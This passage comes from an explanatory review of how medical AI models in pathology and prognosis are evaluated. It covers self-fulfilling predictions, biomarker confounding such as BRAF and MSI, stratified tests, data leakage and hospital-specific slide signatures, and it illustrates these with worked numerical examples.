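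Sayan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy*, asked whether Artera's prognostic model could show which men benefit from irradiating the whole pelvis instead of only the prostate. They used data from 81 men in a randomised trial. In the high-risk group, the wider treatment had a hazard ratio of 0.35 (0.14 to 0.86) for biochemical failure, an early sign of recurrence in blood tests. For the other men, it was 0.66 (0.29 to 1.48). The interaction p-value was 0.30, so the data are quite compatible with an equal effect in both groups, even though only the high-risk group's interval excludes 1. Sayan and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need about 500 men.

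### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

All of these studies compared predictions with outcomes that the predictions had not influenced. Once doctors use a model, they may treat a patient differently because of its prediction, and the patient's outcome then reflects the changed treatment. The outcome is no longer isolated, in the sense used for molecular tests, even though the model does not aim to influence it.

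A prediction can mislead even before this happens, if doctors misread what it means. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that researchers built to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because, in the past, such patients had often received intensive hospital care and done well as a result. The prediction was accurate as long as that care continued, but sending these patients home because of it would have taken the care away.

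van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can continue to score well after doctors start using it. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It decides to reserve the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

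Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the slow group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the fast group, 40 survive with it but only 20 without it. The model correctly learns survival rates of 60% and 40% from the old records. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, and 20 more patients die within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the groups' survival rates has widened.

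The opposite can happen when doctors give extra treatment to patients at high risk. Suppose that without a certain drug, the cancer returns in 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk ones. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group, and the cancer returns in only 15 of 100.

| | Radiotherapy only for patients expected to live longest | Drug only for patients at high risk |
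|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes before the model | 100 deaths | 50 recurrences |
| Bad outcomes after the model | 120 deaths | 25 recurrences |
| AUROC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUROC after | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would keep the first model and withdraw the second. It might also conclude that most of the second model's warnings were false alarms, because 85 of the 100 patients it flagged had no recurrence, even though many of those 85 avoided a recurrence because of the warning.

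The direction of the change in AUROC can be informative if we know how patients were treated before the model was used. In the radiotherapy example, only the fast group's treatment changed, so a wider gap between the groups must mean that the fast group did worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues tabulate all eight combinations of this kind, but only for a simplified setting with two groups, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and no change in the mix of patients. They don't recommend using the table to routinely monitor new models. Their simulations suggest that a harmful model's AUROC can rise even when treatment effects are not unusually strong.

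Calibration is more sensitive to this problem. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The radiotherapy model is not calibrated after deployment, because only 20% of the fast group survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. So a model that stays calibrated after deployment was useless for choosing treatment.

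Developers often retrain a poorly calibrated model on recent data, but here that would make things worse. The retrained model would give the fast group a 20% chance of survival, which would be correct as long as the hospital withheld radiotherapy. The training data would no longer show that these patients once did better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO. If a hospital refuses it to patients after stem-cell transplants because few of them survive, nobody will notice when better equipment would have saved more of them.

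If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient dies, and the prediction would be recorded as correct whether or not the patient could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that doctors cannot learn from such cases, even when the patient would have died anyway.

### What it takes to keep the check honest

The simplest precaution is a silent trial like EAGLE's. A hospital can check a predicted mutation within weeks, but to check predictions of five-year survival it would have to wait more than five years, during which nobody could benefit from them. Even then, the trial would test only the prognosis under current care. A silent trial would have confirmed that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely died, so it would not have revealed the danger of sending them home.

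To test whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions and the rest cannot. The difference in average patient outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of using the model, even if its accuracy changes. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result.

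Such trials have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in five-year deaths from 20% to 17%, researchers would need about 2,600 patients in each group. They would need more if they randomised doctors instead of patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. A positive result would show that the model helped on average, but not which patients gained from which treatment.

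When laboratories have kept the slides from old randomised trials, researchers can check survival predictions without waiting years for the outcomes. Spratt and colleagues used 15 years of follow-up in this way. However, treatment and diagnosis have changed since those trials. Hardly any of the men in RTOG 9408 had the advanced scans that can now find small metastases, so some of them might receive different treatment today.

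Where no suitable trial exists, researchers can use causal inference on ordinary records to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. Van Geloven and colleagues call these estimates "predictions under interventions" and argue that models meant to guide treatment should be built to produce them. The method adjusts for the reasons that some patients got the treatment and others did not. It works only if the records contain all the important reasons, and researchers cannot tell from the records whether they do. In the New Zealand data, one missing piece of medical history probably made a protective drug look harmful.

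*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that a hospital already using a model could also give less weight to outcomes that the model's predictions influenced. The hospital would then have less data, mostly from patients whose doctors never saw a prediction or ignored it. Doctors who continue treatment despite a poor prediction probably have a reason, such as signs of recovery that the model missed, so their patients may do better than others with the same score.

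## If the molecular test agrees with the model, has the model detected the mutation?

A molecular test or a patient's survival can show that a prediction was right, but not how the model arrived at it. Because of confounding, a network can correctly predict a mutation in many patients by responding to something else that tends to occur with it.

BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer are a good example because they are much more common in tumours with MSI. Suppose that developers train a network to predict BRAF mutations, but all it learns to recognise is MSI, which it does perfectly. They test it on 1,000 tumours and sequence every one without error:

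| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable (network gives a high score) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Stable (network gives a low score) | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AUROC for BRAF is calculated by comparing each mutated tumour with each unmutated one, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 48,600 pairs (60 × 810), the mutated tumour is unstable and the other is stable, so the network ranks them correctly. In 3,600 pairs (40 × 90), the reverse is true and the network ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 37,800 pairs, both tumours have the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (48,600 + 18,900) / 90,000, or 0.75.

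That would look respectable, since *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer* lists several published BRAF models with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80. But this network gives all 150 unstable tumours one score and all 850 stable tumours another, so its AUROC within each group is 0.5. A doctor who already knows a patient's MSI status would learn nothing more about BRAF from the score.

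The sequencing in this example is sound. Its result depends on the mutation, and the network has no access to that result and cannot influence it. The sequencing confirms that the network ranks these tumours better than chance, but it does not show that the network detects the mutation.

### Which patients would get the wrong treatment

BRAF mutations and MSI occur together because a BRAF mutation can lead to MSI. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* explains that the mutation often leads the cell to attach methyl groups to many genes, which switches them off. If the repair gene MLH1 is one of them, the tumour loses mismatch repair and develops MSI. But many BRAF-mutated tumours never lose MLH1, and tumours in people with Lynch syndrome usually have MSI without a BRAF mutation.

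MSI is a reason to give checkpoint inhibitors, while the most common BRAF mutation is a reason to give a BRAF inhibitor with a drug that blocks EGFR. If doctors acted on the invented network's predictions without a confirmatory test, 90 patients might get drugs aimed at a mutation they do not have. Another 40 would miss drugs that could help them, and *Aligning computational pathology* describes microsatellite-stable, BRAF-mutated tumours like theirs as particularly aggressive.

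The network's errors could also harm patients' families. When a tumour tests positive for MSI, doctors use the BRAF result to help identify Lynch syndrome, because a BRAF mutation suggests that the repair fault is not inherited. The network would predict a BRAF mutation in every tumour with MSI, including those of patients with Lynch syndrome, which could lead their doctors to conclude that relatives did not need testing.

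### Testing for a borrowed signal

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer to examine how common this problem is. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the study's aim as separating an "ideal" model, which responds only to a biomarker's own effects on the tissue, from a confounded one, which also relies on things like other mutations.

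The researchers tested several existing kinds of model rather than designing a new one, according to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. These included CLAM, which combines tiles using attention weights, and SlideGraph∞, which represents the slide as a graph. For the revised paper, the researchers added models based on TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Some of these added models predicted one biomarker at a time, and others predicted several together.

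The researchers first looked for biomarkers that go together in each collection of patients by calculating an odds ratio for each pair. In the invented example, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 60 to 90 among unstable tumours and 40 to 810 among stable ones, so the odds ratio is 13.5. A ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio below 1 means that the two tend to exclude each other. They also used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the two biomarkers were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same. Because they tested many pairs, they controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the links they report.

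The researchers then did a stratified evaluation. For each biomarker that a model was meant to predict, they split the patients by a factor linked to that biomarker and calculated the AUROC separately in each group. The factor could be another biomarker, the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells and structure look) or its mutational burden (how many mutations it has). In the invented example, splitting by MSI reduces the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.5.

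A low score in a small group can occur by chance, so the researchers also used permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to show what chance alone produces. To test the fall to 0.5 among the stable tumours, one could draw 40 mutated and 810 unmutated tumours at random from the full 1,000, calculate the AUROC, and repeat this thousands of times. About 95% of the draws would give a value between 0.69 and 0.81, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall.

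A stratified permutation test, which the researchers recommend for future studies, can show whether a model's predictions contain any information beyond the linked factor. The test shuffles the BRAF results among the unstable tumours and, separately, among the stable ones. This leaves 60 mutations in one group and 40 in the other, but removes any link between BRAF status and a tumour's appearance within each group. For the network that detects only MSI, every shuffle gives an overall AUROC of exactly 0.75, the same as with the real results. A network that also recognised some effect of the BRAF mutation itself would usually score higher on the real results than on the shuffled ones.

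### What happened within the groups

Dawood and colleagues found that prediction accuracy varied substantially with the status of linked biomarkers and with features such as tumour grade. In colorectal cancer, MSI predictions got worse when the researchers split patients by BRAF status, and vice versa. In breast cancer, predictions of oestrogen receptor status were much less accurate among tumours with a CDH1 mutation.

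A model trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas to detect TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUROC of 0.70 among that collection's high-grade tumours. Its AUROC was 0.36, which is worse than guessing, among high-grade tumours from CPTAC, another American collection.

According to the replies in the Nature Biomedical Engineering file, the likely reason is that TP53 mutations are more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first collection but less frequent in the second. This could explain a fall across all grades, but not the whole fall among high-grade tumours alone, where grade hardly varies. The model may also have relied on another feature that is associated with TP53 mutations in one collection and with their absence in the other, or there may have been so few tumours that chance had a large effect. Two models based on TITAN also fell, from AUROCs of 0.77 on the first collection's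 high-grade tumours to 0.53 and 0.60 on those in CPTAC. The fall is therefore not limited to one type of model, although 0.36 is an extreme case.

In breast cancer, a TP53 model trained on all grades together had an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers trained a separate model for each grade, the AUROC was about 0.73. This suggests that a good part of the original model's performance came from recognising high-grade tumours, which more often have TP53 mutations. The comparison probably overstates the effect because each separate model was trained on fewer patients. Testing a model trained on all grades within each grade avoids that problem, and the researchers report pronounced drops in performance at predicting hormone receptor status in low- and medium-grade tumours.

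### Why a new hospital may not expose the problem

The researchers could see the TP53 model fail on CPTAC because the link between grade and mutation was different there. External validation is much less useful when the same link holds in the new patients. Unlike the quirks of one hospital's slides, the link between BRAF and MSI comes from the biology of the tumours, so it exists at most hospitals.

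Suppose that the network that detects only MSI is tested at three more hospitals, each with 150 unstable and 850 stable tumours:

| | BRAF mutated, of 150 unstable | BRAF mutated, of 850 stable | AUROC for BRAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as before | 60 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Stronger link | 75 | 25 | 0.83 |
| No link | 15 | 85 | 0.50 |

Testing at the first hospital would seem to confirm that the network detects BRAF mutations, testing at the second would make it look better than its developers had thought, and only testing at the third would reveal the problem. Dawood and colleagues say that their own external results could likewise rise or fall with the strength of such links.

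Real collections differ in this way. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* reports that about 30% of non-inherited unstable tumours have a BRAF mutation, while in the main test set of Gustav and colleagues, 54% of all unstable tumours had one. But a hospital with no link between BRAF mutations and MSI would be very unusual. To find out whether a network can tell BRAF from MSI, researchers have to look separately at the tumours that have one without the other.

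### Reviewers' objections

Three anonymous reviewers read the study for the journal. One called it excellent and thought it should be required reading in the field, with some corrections. The other two were more critical.

The first question was whether the problem lay with the particular models. Others had reported good results from models that predict many biomarkers together, so the researchers added TITAN. Models that predicted several biomarkers at once had the same weakness as those that predicted one, even though they could have learned from the links between biomarkers. This answers the question well for the kinds of model now in use, but a different training method might still do better.

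The other critic suspected that differences between groups of patients, rather than biology, explained the results. The researchers replied that breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker were similar in age and sex but differed in tumour grade. They also repeated the analysis in 717 White patients, where the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor fell from 0.85 in the whole group to 0.66 in those with grade 1 tumours. This makes race an unlikely explanation for the drop, but does not rule out differences in how hospitals treated the tissue.

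The same reviewer asked whether the models had too few examples of each combination of mutations. The researchers agreed that richer data would help, but argued that no realistic dataset could cover nearly all the combinations. That may be too pessimistic for a single pair such as BRAF and MSI, which has only four combinations. A large consortium could deliberately collect more examples of the two rare combinations.

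The critics' objections may not be fully settled, because the editors accepted the revised paper when only the favourable reviewer had sent a second report.

### Comparing the model with something simpler

Stratified evaluation requires researchers to know which factor to split by. An easier check is to compare the model with a simple baseline, a prediction from one obvious fact already available. Pathologists routinely grade tumours from the H&E slide, so Dawood and colleagues compared their models with predictions from grade alone. The University of Warwick's announcement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports that for certain tasks the AI reached just over 80% and grade alone about 75%. It calls these figures accuracy scores, although the study's main measure was AUROC.

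A gain of about five percentage points may be worth having where scanning is cheap. But a reader who saw only the 80% would probably credit the network with all of it. If a model cannot beat grade, "we've just automated a shortcut", says Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, who co-wrote the study.

Sartori, Rollo and colleagues (2026) included a baseline in the design of their study, *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images*. A mutational signature is the characteristic pattern of DNA changes left by a cause such as tobacco smoke, sunlight or failed mismatch repair. Their network, Hist2Sig, estimates how many of a tumour's mutations come from each of 30 signatures. They trained it on 7,063 patients with 29 types of cancer.

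The type of cancer alone predicts much of the molecular test result. Tobacco damage is common in lung cancer and sunlight damage in melanoma, so a network that only recognised lung or skin tissue could appear to detect mutational processes from the slide. Sartori and colleagues therefore trained a second model whose only input was the type of cancer, so it gives the same prediction for every tumour of a given type, such as lung adenocarcinoma.

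Each model's score was based on how many of each tumour's three largest signatures it identified correctly. In cross-validation, Hist2Sig had the higher average score in 19 of the 29 cancer types. Its lead was largest in colon cancer (30 percentage points), followed by prostate cancer (20 points) and glioblastoma, a brain tumour (18 points). Where the baseline was better, it led by at most 6 points.

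The external test was less favourable. It covered 193 CPTAC tumours of five types:

| Cancer | Hist2Sig's lead over the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | +15 |
| Pancreatic | +13 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | −2 |
| Lung squamous cell | −5 |
| Kidney | −11 |

In the external results, Hist2Sig's typical score was about 0.77 for four of the five cancers: both lung cancers, glioblastoma and pancreatic cancer. A score of 1 means that the predicted mix of signatures has exactly the right proportions. Although these scores look fairly good, a baseline that used only the type of cancer made significantly better predictions in lung squamous cell cancer. The results for glioblastoma and pancreatic cancer are more convincing because Hist2Sig beat the baseline on new patients.

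Beating this baseline shows that the slide contains information beyond the type of cancer, but that information could still be only a correlate of the mutational processes. Hist2Sig gained most in colon cancer, where tumours with MSI have a distinctive signature and appearance, so much of that gain may have come from recognising MSI. Sartori and colleagues accept that their results cannot show that the network recognises the processes themselves.

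### How much of a BRAF prediction is MSI?

The colorectal study by Gustav and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much a network gains from MSI. They trained one network to predict many genetic changes at once, using 731 patients, and tested it on 645 others, 177 of whom had unstable tumours. They also published how many patients had each combination of MSI and mutation. From these counts we can calculate what a perfect MSI detector would score for each gene if it had no other information:

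| Gene | Mutated, of 177 unstable | Mutated, of 468 stable | Network's AUROC | Perfect MSI detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNF43 | 123 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BRAF | 96 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| KRAS | 17 | 197 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

(KRAS mutations are rarer in unstable tumours, so for KRAS the detector gives stable tumours the higher score.)

The match is close for all three genes. Even the modest figure for KRAS is no better than one could get from MSI alone, so it isn't evidence that the model detects even a weak signal of the mutation itself.

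This does not prove that the network used only MSI. The network detected MSI imperfectly (AUROC 0.93), so if its BRAF score had been just a copy of its MSI score, its AUROC for BRAF would have been about 0.74 instead of 0.78. Some of the difference may be a real BRAF signal. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer*, gives AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 among stable tumours for genes including BRAF. An AUROC of 0.65 for BRAF in those tumours would raise the overall figure from 0.74 to about 0.77.

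With only 39 BRAF-mutated stable tumours, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.75, so the signal is probably real but weak. A pathologist who reviewed the most influential tiles suggested the signal might come from tumour budding, in which small clusters of cancer cells break away at the tumour's edge. For the gene BMPR2, the test set had only three mutated stable tumours, far too few to distinguish a BMPR2 signal from an MSI signal. Stratified tests generally have this problem, because the more strongly two biomarkers are linked, the fewer patients have one without the other.

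The network scored one unstable tumour 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for a BRAF mutation, although the tumour's BRAF gene was normal. It scored another unstable tumour only 0.14 for a KRAS mutation, although that tumour had one.

Gustav and colleagues also trained a version without MSI as a target. The AUROC for BRAF barely changed, falling from 0.83 to 0.82 in one group of test patients and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. The network can learn what unstable tumours look like without MSI labels, because recognising them helps it predict the BRAF labels.

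### When a correlate is good enough

Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance of unstable tumours as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". They have a point, because every prediction of this kind relies on a consequence of the mutation or on something that accompanies it. When a BRAF mutation leads to the loss of MLH1, the resulting crowds of immune cells are an indirect consequence of the mutation. On this view, splitting patients by MSI removes part of what the network is supposed to detect.

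But this does not help a doctor choose a drug. Many unstable tumours have no BRAF mutation, and they look much like those that do. Hospitals often already know a patient's MSI status, so the useful figure is how much the BRAF prediction adds to it.

In triage, a model can save work even if it detects only a correlate of the mutation, because a laboratory will sequence the flagged tumours anyway. In the invented example, sequencing the 150 tumours with high scores would find 60 BRAF mutations, compared with about 15 in 150 tumours chosen at random. Dawood and colleagues accept this use if a molecular test confirms the result. They also see a role for such models in research, such as choosing which samples to send for expensive tests.

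However, triage usually requires high sensitivity, and a correlate can be of little use for that. To find 95 of the 100 BRAF mutations, the laboratory would have to sequence all 150 unstable tumours and about 744 of the stable ones, chosen at random because the network cannot rank them. That is 894 tests instead of 1,000. Triage for MSI itself required only 423 tests, using a network with realistic error rates.

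The savings also last only as long as the link does. If BRAF mutations became rarer among unstable tumours, the laboratory would notice, because fewer of the flagged tumours would test positive. If they became more common among stable tumours, the network would miss more patients, but a laboratory that sequenced only the flagged tumours would not notice, because of verification bias.

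## How do the answers leak into the test?

Some misleading links, such as the one between BRAF mutations and MSI, hold at most hospitals, but others exist only in the data that researchers collected. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from the way people collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, because the relationship is missing from the cases the scientific claim is about. It can occur even if the laboratory has sequenced every tumour correctly.

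Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and they regard this as a lower bound. In their own case study, on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. They distinguish eight types, shown here with invented examples from pathology:

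| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Developers score the network on its own training patients |
| Processing all the data together | Developers copy the rare positive slides to balance the data, then split it, so copies end up on both sides |
| Selecting features on all the data | Developers use every patient's result to choose the best image features, then split the patients |
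| Duplicates | The same slide is in the collection under two names |
| Illegitimate inputs | The network also receives the patient's drug list, which includes a drug given because of the mutation |
| Wrong order in time | Developers test a model for future patients on people diagnosed before the training patients |
| Dependent samples | One patient's slides are on both sides of the split |
| Unrepresentative test set | Developers leave out tumours with borderline results |

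### One patient on both sides of the split

Tiles from one slide share a tumour, a stain and a scan. If developers shuffle all their tiles before splitting them into training and test sets, the network can score well by recognising patients whose answers it has already learned. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Bussola and colleagues found this can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%.

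Keeping each slide's tiles together does not prevent leakage if slides from the same patient are split between the training and test sets. This happened in Coudray and colleagues' 2018 study of mutation prediction in lung cancer, which Kapoor and Narayanan give as an example of dependent samples. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's performance collapsed when Oner and colleagues later separated the patients properly. The 2018 study's published AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.856 for six genes are therefore probably too high.

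Ebbert and Della Corte measured how much a classifier can gain from familiarity with a slide. They used features from seven foundation models to classify small patches of nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient, as benign or as one of three grades of cancer. The classifier was right 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the foundation model, when it had trained on other patches from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% of the time when it had trained only on the other eight slides. All nine slides came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the gap. Real differences between the tumours may explain some of it, and nine slides is a small sample. But the features could also be used to identify which slide a patch came from at least 81% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

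Splitting the data by patient prevents this kind of leakage, but readers often cannot tell whether researchers did so. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* found that none of the papers it examined gave enough detail to judge.

### Tuning on the test patients

Test answers can also reach the model through its developers, if they report whichever of several versions did best on the test patients. Take 20 networks that have no ability at all, tested on 100 patients of whom 15 have a mutation. By chance, their AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

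√((15 + 85 + 1) / (12 × 15 × 85)) ≈ 0.08.

If the 20 networks' scores are unrelated, the best of them will have an AUROC of about 0.65 on average. Versions of a single network usually make similar predictions, so the effect is smaller in practice.

Thresholds can leak in the same way, as they did when Echle and colleagues estimated that AI could spare about half of patients a molecular test. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* recommends splitting the patients before any colour correction, feature selection or tuning. It also recommends nested cross-validation, in which developers make all their choices by cross-validation within the training patients and use the test patients only to score the result. Developers should then test a locked model on patients from elsewhere.

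### Test slides in the pretraining data

Even if developers split their labelled patients correctly, a foundation model may already have trained on the test slides. If it trained on images alone, the effect is probably small. Its features may suit those slides unusually well, but its training data did not include their mutation results. The risk is greater for vision-language models, which answer questions about a slide in words, because they also train on text about each patient.

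Zhang and colleagues traced patient identifiers from The Cancer Genome Atlas through eight training collections and four test sets for such models. One training collection, WSI-Bench, included 92.3% of the patients in one outside test set and all the patients in another, WSI-VQA. It also included 83.1% of the patients in its own test set. WSI-VQA's training set shared no patients with its test set, but every test patient came from a site that had also supplied training patients.

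Zhang and colleagues did not check which slides the underlying image models had trained on, since developers often do not publish this. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) contains a hint that overlap between training and test slides affects results. It ranked 20 models by how robust their features are to differences between hospitals. Midnight-12k, which had trained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas, came seventh on Dutch lymph-node slides but first on slides from the atlas. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because Midnight-12k also came first on a set of oesophageal slides, and other models trained on the atlas did not have the same advantage.

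*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes a dataset with a stricter split, called CleanSlide, whose training, validation and test sets share no patients or sites.

### Why a shared hospital matters

Consider a network that cannot recognise a mutation but can tell two hospitals apart by their staining. The laboratory has sequenced everyone correctly:

| | Mutated | Not mutated | Total |
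|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (darker stain) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Hospital B (paler stain) | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If the network trained on earlier patients from both hospitals, it has learned that darker slides more often come from mutated tumours. Of the 7,500 pairs of a mutated and an unmutated tumour, it ranks 3,600 correctly and 600 incorrectly, and 3,300 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore 0.70, even though none of the test patients were in the training set. At a third hospital with its own stain, the network would do no better than guessing.

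The hospital is a confounder because it affects both the look of the slide and the chance of a mutation. Whether it also causes leakage depends on where people will use the model. For a claim about new hospitals, it does, because the network could learn what A's and B's stains imply only from patients at those hospitals. For a claim about future patients at A and B, the link may well persist, but then the model's output only reflects which hospital the patient is in, which doctors already know. Kapoor and Narayanan count unrepresentative test sets as leakage, which earlier lists did not, because, like other kinds of leakage, they let spurious correlations inflate the test score. One of their examples is a pneumonia model that failed at a second hospital because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

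### Hospitals that a network can recognise

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that this problem affects real data. They used slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas and studied six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer. For each cancer, they trained a network to identify the hospital that supplied a slide. The average AUROC for telling one hospital from the others ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in kidney cancer.

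This site signature can come from how a hospital preserves tissue, how long it leaves the slide in each dye, and how it scans the result. Patients also differ between hospitals, but a network that Howard and colleagues gave only clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. Most of the signature therefore probably comes from the preparation and scanning of the slides.

The answers also varied between hospitals. In breast cancer, those that varied included hormone receptor status, TP53 mutations, genetic ancestry and whether the disease progressed within three years. A network could therefore use the signature to predict any of them.

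### Keeping each hospital on one side

To measure how much this matters, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. The ordinary kind can put patients from one hospital in both the training and test groups. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of a hospital's patients in the same group.

Allocating whole hospitals at random could leave one group with most of the positive cases. Howard and colleagues avoided this with quadratic programming, which finds the lowest value of a quadratic expression under set constraints. In essence, the program looks for the allocation of hospitals that minimises the sum of

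(nᵍʳ − Nʳ/3)²

over all groups g and results r. Here nᵍʳ is the number of patients in group g with result r, and Nʳ is the number with that result overall. The constraint is that every hospital goes into exactly one group.

They tested 58 features, including mutations, tumour types, survival and ancestry. Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC, and 20 were no longer significantly detectable. Some of the larger changes were:

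| Prediction | Cancer | Ordinary AUROC | Preserved-site AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| ALK fusion | Lung, squamous | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Progression within three years | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Predictions with a clear basis in the tissue, such as hormone receptor status in breast cancer, changed little. Several mutation predictions also held up, including TP53 in breast cancer and STK11 in lung cancer. BRAF mutations and MSI remained detectable in colorectal cancer. The MSI finding is consistent with the good results Echle and colleagues later got on whole collections left out of training.

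The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks wrongly predicted African ancestry for tiles from its patients more often in ordinary cross-validation than in preserved-site cross-validation. This comparison is based on only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry, but it is the error one would expect from a network that recognised the hospital.

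A feature that fails the stricter test may still be visible on slides. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance could have shifted their AUROCs substantially, which may explain why a few fell well below 0.5. The method can also remove a real biological link that occurs at only one hospital. RNF43's failure was probably a false alarm, since the network by Gustav and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 0.86 for it on external patients, perhaps by recognising MSI. Howard and colleagues balanced the groups perfectly for 32 of the 58 features, and all seven serious imbalances were in colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had supplied slides.

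### Why correcting the colours was not enough

Stain normalisation adjusts each image towards a standard set of colours. Colour augmentation changes the colours at random during training so that the network cannot rely on them. Howard and colleagues tried several versions of both, but the networks became only modestly worse at identifying hospitals. With every form of normalisation, the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 in all six cancers.

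Images from different hospitals also differ in texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Changing the colours barely affected these differences. A program could try to standardise texture too, but Howard and colleagues warn that this would probably erase information about the tumour.

Colour correction also failed to remove a difference in staining itself. Howard and colleagues added an artificial staining fault to some breast cancer slides from a single hospital and trained a network to identify the altered slides. The network's AUROC was 1.00, and even converting the images to grey lowered it only to 0.934.

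The corrections still helped somewhat. When each hospital's data was kept together, 17.5% to 26.8% of predictable features became undetectable with normalisation or augmentation, compared with 35.7% without either. Howard and colleagues recommend continuing to use the corrections, but not as a substitute for keeping each hospital's data together.

### Do foundation models ignore the hospital?

Foundation models train on slides from many more patients, but this may not teach them to ignore such differences. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that their training rewards them for capturing any recurring difference between images, including technical ones.

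de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancers and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is

(neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all the patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, was above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its features 99% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

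The centre also influenced mistakes. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patch of that type came from the same centre as the test patch in more than 95% of cases. If the centre made no difference, this would happen in about 20% of cases.

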